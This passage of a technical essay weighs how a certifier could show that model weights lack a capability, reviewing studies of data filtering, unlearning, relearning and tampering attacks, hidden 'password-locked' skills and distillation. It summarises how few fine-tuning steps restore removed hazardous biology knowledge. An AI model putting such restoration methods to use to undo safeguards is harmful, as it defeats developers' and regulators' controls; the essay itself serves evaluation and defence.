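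Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so this looked like good evidence that the ability was already there. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Qwen may also have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards cause the model to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and instead argues that random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers in a stronger model because it produces fewer of them.

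If the stored-answer explanation is right, the training did reveal something, but only the answers to one examination. For a certifier, that is a false alarm. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, largely got round the problem by generating new arithmetic questions that no model could have memorised. They tested copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at successive points of its training:

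- An early copy, which had seen 34 billion fragments of text, gained about half a point, whether the rewards were true or random.
- A copy from the end of the main run, after 3.9 trillion fragments, started at 2.5 per cent. It gained 79.5 points on average with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones.
- A copy that had gone through a further 5 billion fragments of more carefully chosen text started at 13.5 per cent. It gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards, because four of its eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent.

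The last of these results is fragile. Across the twelve copies from that later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies averaged a gain of more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of choosing its words. They often report the best of several runs, but picking the best run requires the answer key, so the averages are fairer evidence.

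In another of their results, two copies of the model both scored 3.5 per cent. After the same training with true rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other reached 55 per cent. No ordinary test at certification would have distinguished the two copies, because such tests don't measure what Mao and colleagues call *reachability*, the highest average score that any allowed training procedure can reach from given weights within a given budget. An experiment with one procedure gives a lower bound on reachability. A large gain therefore proves that the weights are convertible, but a small gain may mean only that the experimenter chose a poor procedure.

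### Did the base model already have the skill?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues named the usual explanation the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly determines the form of its answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the s1 experiment that the ability to reason was latent in the original weights.

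The model seems to pick up mostly a way of working from the training examples, such as reasoning at length or finding the relevant file before editing it. A grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions in s1 to be correct. Shen and colleagues trained on up to 7,400 coding examples and found no difference between those they had checked against a reference and those they had not checked. If the examples were teaching the subject, errors on that scale ought to hurt performance.

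Hard tasks have many steps, which also helps explain how a small change can produce a large gain. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time almost never finishes. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, it finishes 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Dettmers, one of the SERA researchers, describes an open model with eight billion weights that solved roughly none of the SWE-bench tasks because it kept miscopying function names. Software that matched each misspelt name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7 per cent, software that closed its unfinished commands raised it to 14, and further repairs of this sort raised it to 24, all without any further training.

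If tuning only turns an existing skill into the default, the base model should find the same solutions when it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 and, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found that base models catch up with their tuned versions once both have many attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' own results for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, the base model was still well behind at sixteen attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. With sixteen attempts, the base model solved 30 per cent and the tuned one 40. The ratio between them fell from nearly 2 to about 1.3, but the gap in percentage points did not close.

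They then looked for where the tuning acts. They let the base model write each answer, but substituted the tuned model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the tuned model's habitual opening, recovered 35 per cent of the gain on its own. So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution. But when the researchers used the base model's own first choice at the same positions, most of the benefit from the later substitutions vanished. The tuned model was making a few decisions that the base model would not have made, and it's hard to say whether it had learned those decisions or only come to prefer them.

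A model can also pass the sampling test by luck if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999^256, or 23 per cent. Failure is weak evidence that the skill is absent, because the researchers may have stopped sampling too soon. The test also treats a skill as either present or absent, but the evidence suggests that skills are often partly present, so it would be more useful to measure how much the training had to add.

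### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose such a measure. Imagine a computer program that has access to a model's weights and must answer questions of some kind, such as school mathematics problems. The program may contain a prompt, some training data or an adapter. How short can it be and still reach a given score? In their notation, T is the task with its marking rule, δ the target score, θ the weights and P a program:

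C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, given θ, scores at least δ on T.

They call this length the *task complexity* given the model. Written without θ, C(T_δ) is the length that a program needs when it has no model to draw on. The difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the amount of information that the weights hold about the task.

The researchers prove that no procedure can compute C exactly for every task, so they estimated it by building many programs and keeping the shortest one for each score. They measured a program's length as the size of its script plus any data or adapter it carried, excluding standard software libraries. Programs built from prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, those built from small training sets did best in the middle range, and those built from adapters did best at the longest lengths.

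The program is assumed to keep the data short by storing it in a code built from the model's own predictions. A fragment to which the model gives a probability of q then takes −log₂ q bits. A fragment with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. New information therefore takes more bits to store than text on familiar matters.

With an empty prompt, three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. The script alone must account for at least 2,832 of those bits, so the part specific to mathematics was at most about 190 bytes, roughly as long as two lines of print. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human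 translations.

The best scores required longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent with 151 kilobytes, and going beyond that hardly improved its score. Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score of 67.6 per cent. The same architecture with random weights never scored above 1.1 per cent, whatever the researchers trained it on. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, scores levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new copy of its weights.

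Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement on versions of the models that had gone through the developers' own later tuning, known as post-training. The tuned models scored higher, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely improved their scores further. The researchers conclude that strong performance after post-training takes a program of less than a kilobyte. In their reading, the first training run makes the ability reachable, often with a program of megabytes or more, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed. Part of this reduction may be because the developers' post-training data included the training sets for the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks.

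The measure also answers an objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few examples, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Their observation can be compatible with the hypothesis because the length depends on the target score. Reaching a score of 70 per cent may take half a kilobyte, while the next ten points take hundreds of times as much.

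### Revealed, taught or supplied, in bytes

A program's length helps distinguish revealed abilities from taught ones, because a program can't teach more than it contains. If a 190-byte program turns a model that fails school mathematics into one that passes, the mathematics was already in the weights. By contrast, a program that teaches the accountant's new tax statute must contain nearly all of its rates and thresholds, because the model has never seen them and gives each figure a low probability.

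A small C(T_δ | θ) suggests that the model already had the ability only if C(T_δ), the length without the model, is large. A program that sorts a list of names is short whatever weights it has access to, so its shortness isn't evidence about the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that they can't measure C(T_δ), since nobody knows the shortest way to do school mathematics without a model, but the failure of the models with random weights suggests that it is large. A better comparison would use a model whose first training run contained nothing on the subject, like the one behind talkie-1930-coder, which learned to program only in later training.

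The measure would fail if a program could draw on abilities from elsewhere, since a single line of code can forward every question to a general model on another computer. The definition therefore requires the program to contain everything it uses apart from the question and the weights. Software libraries do not count towards the program's length, however, so someone could still hide a great deal in one, as the researchers acknowledge.

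All the published lengths are upper bounds. A 545-byte program shows that 545 bytes are enough, but 300 might also be enough. The researchers tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few adjustable weights, but they do not know whether they were near the limit. The figure of 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 may only mean that retraining the whole model was the best method they had for gaining the last few points, so it should not be read as the amount of mathematics that the base model lacked.

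A program's length also doesn't measure how much work it took to find. An adapter can be a small file even if its maker trained it on 395,000 mathematics problems, as these researchers did.

### What this does to the chemistry certificate

The certificate from the first section can use this measure of size. If the budget B is a length in bytes, the certificate claims that

C(t_L | M) > B for every task t outside chemistry.

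For the certificate to hold, no program of B bytes or fewer can get model M to level L on any such task. Proving this requires a lower bound on C, but the researchers' method can only produce upper bounds.

Suppose a certifier finds that a 600-byte prompt, made up of brief instructions and two examples, raises the chemistry model's programming score from 4 to 50 per cent. Nobody could teach programming in 600 bytes, so the ability was already in the weights, and anyone who has them can bring it out. The certifier should refuse to certify the weights, and could at most certify the hosted product with its filter in place.

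If the shortest program the certifier finds takes 300 kilobytes, about as much as a short novel, it could hold a compact programming course, so the further training may have partly taught the ability. To check, the certifier can give the same training data to the competitor's model, which has seen only chemical data. If the first company's model learns to program and the competitor's does not, the difference was in the weights. Before relying on such a result, the certifier could practise the search on password-locked models, in which researchers have hidden a known skill.

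Setting the budget for further training in money also has faults. For $280, Shen and colleagues raised a general model's score on software repair from 24.4 to 38.9 per cent. A certificate that assumes a budget of $300 would therefore have to hold after training on about 1,500 good examples in any subject a customer might choose. The chemistry model has been tuned to refuse such work, so it might improve less, or it might improve faster if the refusals are all that limit it.

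The certifier would also have to spend the $300 on the right data. Shen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 4,776 examples from an older method, SWE-smith, which they estimate cost 52 cents each. That data would have cost about $2,500, yet the model scored 25.3 per cent, hardly better than with no training. A certifier who had tried only that data would have concluded that the model is hard to convert, although $75 worth of other data adds nine points. Conversion also gets cheaper after certification. Shen and colleagues have published more than 200,000 of their recorded examples, so the next person pays only for the training.

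A limit on computing would not catch any of these gains. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual training precision, so the s1 run used no more than about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, a forty-thousandth of the draft treaty's general ceiling of 10^24. A limit on the number of examples would also fail, since Wang and colleagues needed only one. A limit on the number of attempts would catch their run but not s1, which used none. The certificate has to state separate limits on data, computing and money, because a modification that stays within one limit can still be large in the others.

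## Models that never saw a domain during training

The competitor in the chemistry example trained its model on chemical data alone, so the model has no programming ability that a better prompt could bring out. A later owner could still try to teach it programming. How well leaving programming out of the training data protects against this depends on how much the owner has to teach and how much the model can reuse from other subjects.

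Developers can also leave a subject out on purpose through *data filtering*, which removes text about it before the first training run, whereas unlearning comes afterwards. Since 2025, several groups have tried to teach filtered models the missing subject through further training. Filtering has resisted these attempts best when the missing material was a body of specific facts.

### A model that stops at 1930

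*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the cleanest case of a model trained without programming data. The researchers trained a base model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Among other things, they wanted to find out whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program in a modern language.

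For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of computing on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The twins scored similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The web model did better on tests of knowledge, but dropping the questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The researchers suspect that poor scanning of old print explains part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The twins' training texts therefore differ in quality as well as subject.

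The researchers tested programming by giving HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to pairs of old-text and web-text models of several sizes. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and an exercise counted as solved if any of a hundred attempts was right. Even with this generous scoring, the old-text models did far worse than the web-text models. Every correct answer from the old-text models was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

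In one exercise, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It reproduced the first function with a minus sign in place of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies its examples with occasional errors would also sometimes produce that answer in a hundred attempts.

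The more important finding for a certifier is that the old-text models improved slowly but steadily on this test as they grew, although none was trained on any code. A filtered model's success rate may be close to zero at one size and well above it at another. Once the rate is above zero, repeated attempts can produce a success and reinforcement learning can raise the rate.

### A hundred thousand recorded repairs

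A few weeks after talkie's release, the developer ricdomolm modified it far more heavily. *talkie-1930-coder* (2026) reports fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 trajectories, which are recordings of a coding agent at work, including its commands and edits. The trajectories came from SWE-smith, the older source of examples that Shen and colleagues had compared with their own. *talkie-web-coder* reports the same training on the web twin. Both fine-tuned models then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the same simple agent loop.

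| Text in the first training run | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

One standard deviation either side of the average gives a range of 3.8 to 5.2 per cent for the 1930 model and 4.7 to 6.8 per cent for the web model, so the ranges overlap. Two of the three web runs and two of the five 1930 runs solved 23 tasks each, so most of the web model's lead comes from its other run, which solved 31. If the models were equally good, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of a difference this large, according to a standard significance test (Welch's t-test).

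That doesn't show that the models are equal. With eight runs in all, the data would also fit a true three-point lead for the web model, which would be more than half its score. The variation between runs also reflects only randomness in generating answers, because ricdomolm trained each model once. A second training run might have changed either average.

Both scores are low, and the models' size doesn't explain why. In *mini-coder*, an earlier project by the same developer, two general models from the Qwen family with 1.7 and 4 billion weights solved 18.6 and 26.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after similar training. They were a fraction of talkie's size, though they were trained on four times as many trajectories and tested in a somewhat different set-up. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's first training run prepared it for programming much better than either twin's did.

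The comparison between the twins is weak because both may be solving only the easiest repairs, where the request more or less names the line to change. ricdomolm gives totals rather than lists of the tasks each model solved. The web twin is also a poor stand-in for a capable general model, and a base model that had read a great deal of code might have been far ahead of the 1930 model. The result therefore supports only the claim that a model with almost no exposure to computing can learn to make a few real software repairs, and that a weak web model with about as much training does only slightly better.

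The modification was large compared with those in the previous section. The 400,000 trajectories used to train *mini-coder* came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's 100,000 were of similar length, they came to about 1.4 billion, or half a per cent of the text in its first training run. Shen and colleagues estimate that a SWE-smith example costs 52 cents, so talkie's set would cost about $52,000 to produce from scratch at that rate. The same researchers spent $280 to add 14 points to a general model's score.

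### What talkie already knew

Some of the 1930 model's training text was written after 1930. An earlier version with seven billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-billion-weight version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks of this kind happen when a modern document carries the wrong date, or when a later editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival model with an earlier cutoff, also cites the Roosevelt answer as evidence of leakage.

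Leakage probably explains very little of the 4.5 per cent. Some of the leaked text could have been about computers, but the known leaks are about the 1930s and 1940s, and Python first appeared in 1991. The model also managed only one-line programs when given examples, and a model that had read much Python would have done better.

Most of the ability therefore came from fine-tuning. The 1.4 billion tokens amount to several gigabytes of text, which is plenty to learn programming from. But talkie had already learned to read English, follow instructions and do arithmetic from newspapers and patents, and without those abilities the same fine-tuning would have achieved little.

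The twins also give a rough estimate of how much earlier exposure to a subject helps someone who fine-tunes a model later. With only a few examples in the prompt, the web models were far ahead at Python. After training on 100,000 trajectories, the web model led by about 1.3 points, with a wide margin of error. The two tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that omitting a subject protects less as the fine-tuning budget grows. Finding where the protection runs out would require training both twins on a thousand trajectories, then on ten thousand, and plotting the gap.

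### Facts that 300 million tokens did not restore

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering with a more direct attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject, as an adversary with access to the weights might do to recover the missing knowledge.

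The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers add to finished models had typically failed after a few dozen steps, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering outperformed such methods by more than a factor of ten. They observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of two thousand books, so the adversary needs a sizeable library on the missing subject but very little compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about an eighty-thousandth of the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The models withstood this fairly modest budget, but the result doesn't show how they would respond to ten or a hundred times as much text, and talkie's fine-tuning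 used perhaps five times the 300 million tokens tested here.

The tests mostly measured what a model knew, which is a proxy for whether it could help someone carry out a harmful project. The experiment also covered only one subject and one model size. A certifier could reasonably accept it as evidence about that subject at that budget, but a claim about all subjects outside chemistry would need much more evidence.

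The filtered models' main weakness was that they could use the missing information without further training. They did so when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. This is partly a supplied ability, since the facts came from outside the model. But the skill of reading a technical passage and applying it was in the weights, and filtering hadn't affected it. The same could happen if someone pasted the accountant's tax statute into a prompt.

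The protection from filtering a domain out of the training data depends on how easily people can get the missing facts. Filtering does little if the facts are in any library, because a customer with the weights can look them up and put them in the prompt, but it does more if the facts are scarce. For open weights, a certificate based on filtering therefore has to state which documents the certifier assumes the customer can put in the prompt.

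### Filtering fragment by fragment

Most filters drop whole documents. If a newspaper report on a hospital merger contains two sentences of medicine, the filter has to either discard the whole report or let the medicine through. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (one of talkie's creators) tested a filter that labels individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Training can then either hide the labelled tokens from the model or include them in its input without adjusting the weights to predict them.

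One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of several sizes, all small by current standards. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. In the largest models, token filtering produced a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times in medicine, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

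The slowdown compares a filtered model with unfiltered models trained on less computing. Researchers measure each model's *loss* on medical text, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and plot how the loss of unfiltered models falls as training computation grows. Let L₀(c) be the loss of an unfiltered model trained with c FLOP. If a filtered model trained with c FLOP has loss ℓ, they find the smaller amount c′ at which an unfiltered model does equally badly:

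L₀(c′) = ℓ, and slowdown = c / c′.

If a filtered model took 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, a slowdown of 7,000 means it predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10^18 FLOP. With a slowdown of 30, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The ratio of 7,000 measures how weak the filtered model is in medicine when its training ends, not how hard it would be to restore the missing ability. The filtered model can already read and reason about other things, so it may learn medicine much faster than a new model trained from scratch. A large ratio is also awkward for a certifier, because the larger it is, the smaller the unfiltered model that would match the filtered one in medicine. Anyone content with that low level of ability could train such a model with little compute.

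Rathi and Radford therefore tested relearning separately, by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical text and measuring how much they needed to recover. The token-filtered models needed several times as much text as models that had gone through a leading unlearning method, and the gap grew with model size. This is better evidence for a certifier than the slowdown, and it agrees with *Deep Ignorance*. But a model that needs ten times as much text as an easily restored one may still need little text, so the certifier should record the amount as well as the ratio.

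Studies of the historical models show that the loss test can be run without exam questions. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times* and computed how many bits per byte talkie needed to encode each one. Like Vergara-Browne and colleagues, they used a code built from the model's own predictions. The average rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while the results for the modern model Llama-3.1-8B stayed comparatively flat. A certifier could run the same test with programming manuals or court judgments to check whether a filter had worked, but the results would give little evidence of how fast the model could learn the subject.

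### Genomes with gaps

Some models learn from DNA instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence. As a precaution, its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the omission. After the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a small set of sequences from the excluded group, it became better at predicting other members of that group that it hadn't seen. It also outperformed a control copy fine-tuned on viruses of a different kind, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. The recovery was partial, and on a practical prediction task the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

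*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. It also found that a simple statistical method could read some of the relevant information already present in the models' internal activity, without any fine-tuning. That information counts as revealed, although the developers had removed the most directly related sequences from the training data.

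Filtering looks less effective in these results than in *Deep Ignorance*, and a likely reason is that the excluded material overlaps more with the rest of the training data. Viruses depend on the cells they infect and use essentially the same genetic code, so a model that learns the regularities of other genomes also learns something about viruses. Technical facts in a specialist paper are harder to infer from the rest of the training data. The experiments also used different tests and budgets, which may explain some of the difference.

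### Why facts stay out more easily than skills

The measure of task complexity from the previous section helps explain the pattern. If a filter removes a table of a thousand import duties, a program that restores them has to contain nearly all the rates, as with the accountant's tax statute. The length C(T_δ | θ) is then close to C(T_δ), so the weights are almost useless for that task, as a certifier would want.

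A model's weights may still help a great deal with software repair after a filter has removed every line of code from the training data. Repairing software involves reading a complaint, working out what could have caused it, looking in the likely places and checking whether the change worked. Letters, patents and court judgments contain plenty of this kind of reasoning. The filtered data lack the notation and habits specific to programming, and a program that supplies only those can be much shorter than one that must also teach reasoning.

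*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem* (2026) tested models on MoonBit and Gleam, two programming languages with almost no presence in their training data. Fine-tuning taught the models more than examples in the prompt did. Further pretraining on raw code files and documentation worked better still, because fine-tuning required pairs of written descriptions and matching programs. In MoonBit, an 8-billion-parameter model with this extra pretraining scored 36.8 on a version of HumanEval, while a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.8. In Gleam, the larger model scored higher on two of the three tests.

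Those models could already program in other languages, so the further training mainly had to teach them new notation. A filter that removes one programming language and keeps the others therefore achieves very little. The 1930 model had no programming language to build on, and it reached 4.5 per cent after far more training.

That low figure probably reflects the weakness of both base models more than the difficulty of teaching programming to a model that lacks it, because the web twin had seen some code and did about as badly. It is still the best evidence against worrying much about skills, since a certifier might feel safe with any model that has never seen code if 1.4 billion tokens bring one only this far. A fairer test would fine-tune a strong modern model whose developers had filtered all programming, and nothing else, out of its training data.

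Filtering would be harder under a ban on superintelligence, because the relevant abilities, such as planning, persuasion and carrying out long projects, are not confined to particular subjects. A filter for planning would have to remove most histories, novels and business correspondence, and the resulting model would be poor at everything. The historical models give some idea of how much drastic filtering would reduce performance, although scanning errors and the smaller amount of text also lower their scores. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on text from 1700 to 1913, and it scored 43.3 per cent on ARC-Easy. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on web text, has about a fifth as many weights and scored 50.8 per cent. Qwen3-4B scored 77.4 per cent.

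Much of the safety of the competitor's chemistry model comes from its weak general abilities. If it was trained only on compounds and reactions, it can't interpret an English bug report, and anyone who wanted it to program would have to teach it nearly everything. But chemists would probably want it to explain its answers in plain English, and the obvious way to do that is to add general text to the first training run. Each addition makes the model more useful to them and also gives a later owner more to build on.

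The company may also put the missing subjects back itself when it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on a broad mixture of questions and answers, many of which other AI models write. Luo and colleagues argue that this brings modern language and ideas back into a historical model even if explicit anachronisms are filtered out. They accept an answer into their own tuning data only if each of its words occurs in the historical source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the". Talkie's creators used a modern Claude model as the judge in their tuning, and an early version of talkie wrote in listicles after this tuning.

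An ordinary tuning set would do the same for the competitor's model, because it would include programming questions, and even a few thousand could matter. The certifier should therefore run its tests and its trial fine-tuning on the finished assistant, even if the company can show that the first training run used only chemistry data.

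## Removing or blocking a capability after training

The first company in the chemistry example started from a general model, so its product has programming ability in its weights. Training has finished, so the company can no longer filter programming text out of the data. It can train the model further until the ability disappears from the tests, or try to make the weights hard to retrain. In most independent tests so far, a little fine-tuning has defeated both approaches. The best results have come from a method that takes more compute, in which the company uses the model with the suppressed ability only to teach a new model.

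### How unlearning works

Unlearning usually needs two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set. It minimises

−L_forget + α × L_retain,

where each L is the model's loss on that set and α controls how strongly the training protects the retain set. Because of the minus sign, training favours changes that make the model worse on the forget set.

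Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. On text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations in a random direction, so the later stages of the calculation receive little useful information. On text from the retain set, it keeps the activations close to their original values.

Both methods measure only how the model behaves on the examples, so they can succeed by erasing a fact from the weights or by only keeping it from reaching the answer. Blocking a fact probably takes a smaller change than erasing it, and training proceeds by small changes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that earlier researchers concluded unlearning is about as fragile as refusal training, because both mainly obscure knowledge.

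In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test in which they knew where the model stored the facts. They invented people with random birth dates and taught a model the dates by training only the first half of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Accuracy reached 98 per cent. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, although the weights trained on the dates had not changed. Retraining brought it back to 83 per cent.

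### Retraining on some facts to recover others

If an unlearned model answers correctly after someone retrains it on the lost facts, the retraining may have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by splitting the facts. For example, they made a model unlearn the years of several hundred twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event helps very little in working out the year of another, so a large gain on the untrained fifth has to come from information still in the weights. As a check, they did the same retraining with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the other birthdays, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

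They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and chose settings that cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on other material. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining.

For facts from the first training run, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every unlearning method. On the dated events, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent.

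Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent on the invented birthdays. A test that teaches a model new facts and then removes them may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is. The chemistry company has the harder task because its model learned programming in the first training run.

The test has limits that matter for a ban. It needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a skill such as coding is hard to split up this way, because practice on some exercises helps with the others. A low recovery rate also wouldn't prove that the facts were gone, because if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not bring back the rest.

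An unlearned ability may be recoverable without the forgotten data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the scores of models treated with two unlearning methods. Adding five worked examples to the prompt or rewording the question could also raise accuracy more than tenfold. However, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining on the forgotten examples recovers far more than retraining on indirect substitutes. The two studies used different tests and mostly different methods, so a certifier can't rule out that a customer could restore the ability without the forgotten text.

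### Sixteen steps

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The target was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology. The original model answered 70 per cent correctly, and unlearning lowered this to between 24 and 32 per cent. The researchers then tampered with the weights or activations, limiting fine-tuning to 16 weight updates and 128 examples.

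Representation rerouting, another method that works on activations, had the best balance between removal and general performance. The most effective tampering raised its score from 26 per cent to 66. Tampering could raise the score by more than 30 points for every method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples added more than 25 points, and one step could not have taught the model that much biology. In the chemistry certificate's terms, nearly all of this ability was revealed.

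Only Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) held out, with a rise from 28 per cent to 36. But its score for written answers had fallen from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2, and Che and colleagues report that the model often struggled to write fluently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Modest retraining restored 27 points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. The models that recovered little had already collapsed in general use, so a certifier who measured only recovery would rate them best.

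The result also depends on how strongly the tester retrains the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained models under several settings and counted the steps until the WMDP-Bio score passed 60 per cent. With the mildest setting, a TAR model was still at 31 per cent after about 500 steps. With the strongest, it took about 66 steps to pass 60 per cent, and an RMU model took about 23. An untouched Llama model started at 48 per cent and needed 10 steps, so the retraining itself accounts for part of each rise. One of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* took about 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 its developers reported, although the test set-ups differed and this model started at 41 per cent.

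Researchers keep proposing ways to stop retraining from restoring unlearned capabilities. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds an extra training objective, called BECON, to a common unlearning method, NPO. After retraining on 60 examples, the model treated with NPO alone answered 63 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 36 per cent for the model treated with both. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between two methods that had forgotten the same amount, and its addition also reduced the return of held-out facts. However, 60 examples is a small budget, and both results come from the methods' own developers. TAR's developers also reported good results before other groups tested it.

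### Teaching a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when unlearning looks perfect from a model's outputs. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two almost exactly agreed. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

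A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to imitate another is called *distillation*. The student learns only what the teacher's outputs convey, so an ability that the teacher still stores but no longer shows has no obvious way to reach the student.

Real developers have no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students resisted retraining much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model that had never seen the subject. The result also held in arithmetic, where the teachers had lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. However, a poor teacher produced a less robust student, as when RMU left one teacher only 62 per cent accurate on the addition and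 subtraction it was supposed to keep.

The drawback is that the developer has to train a whole new model. To save some of the cost, the researchers tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

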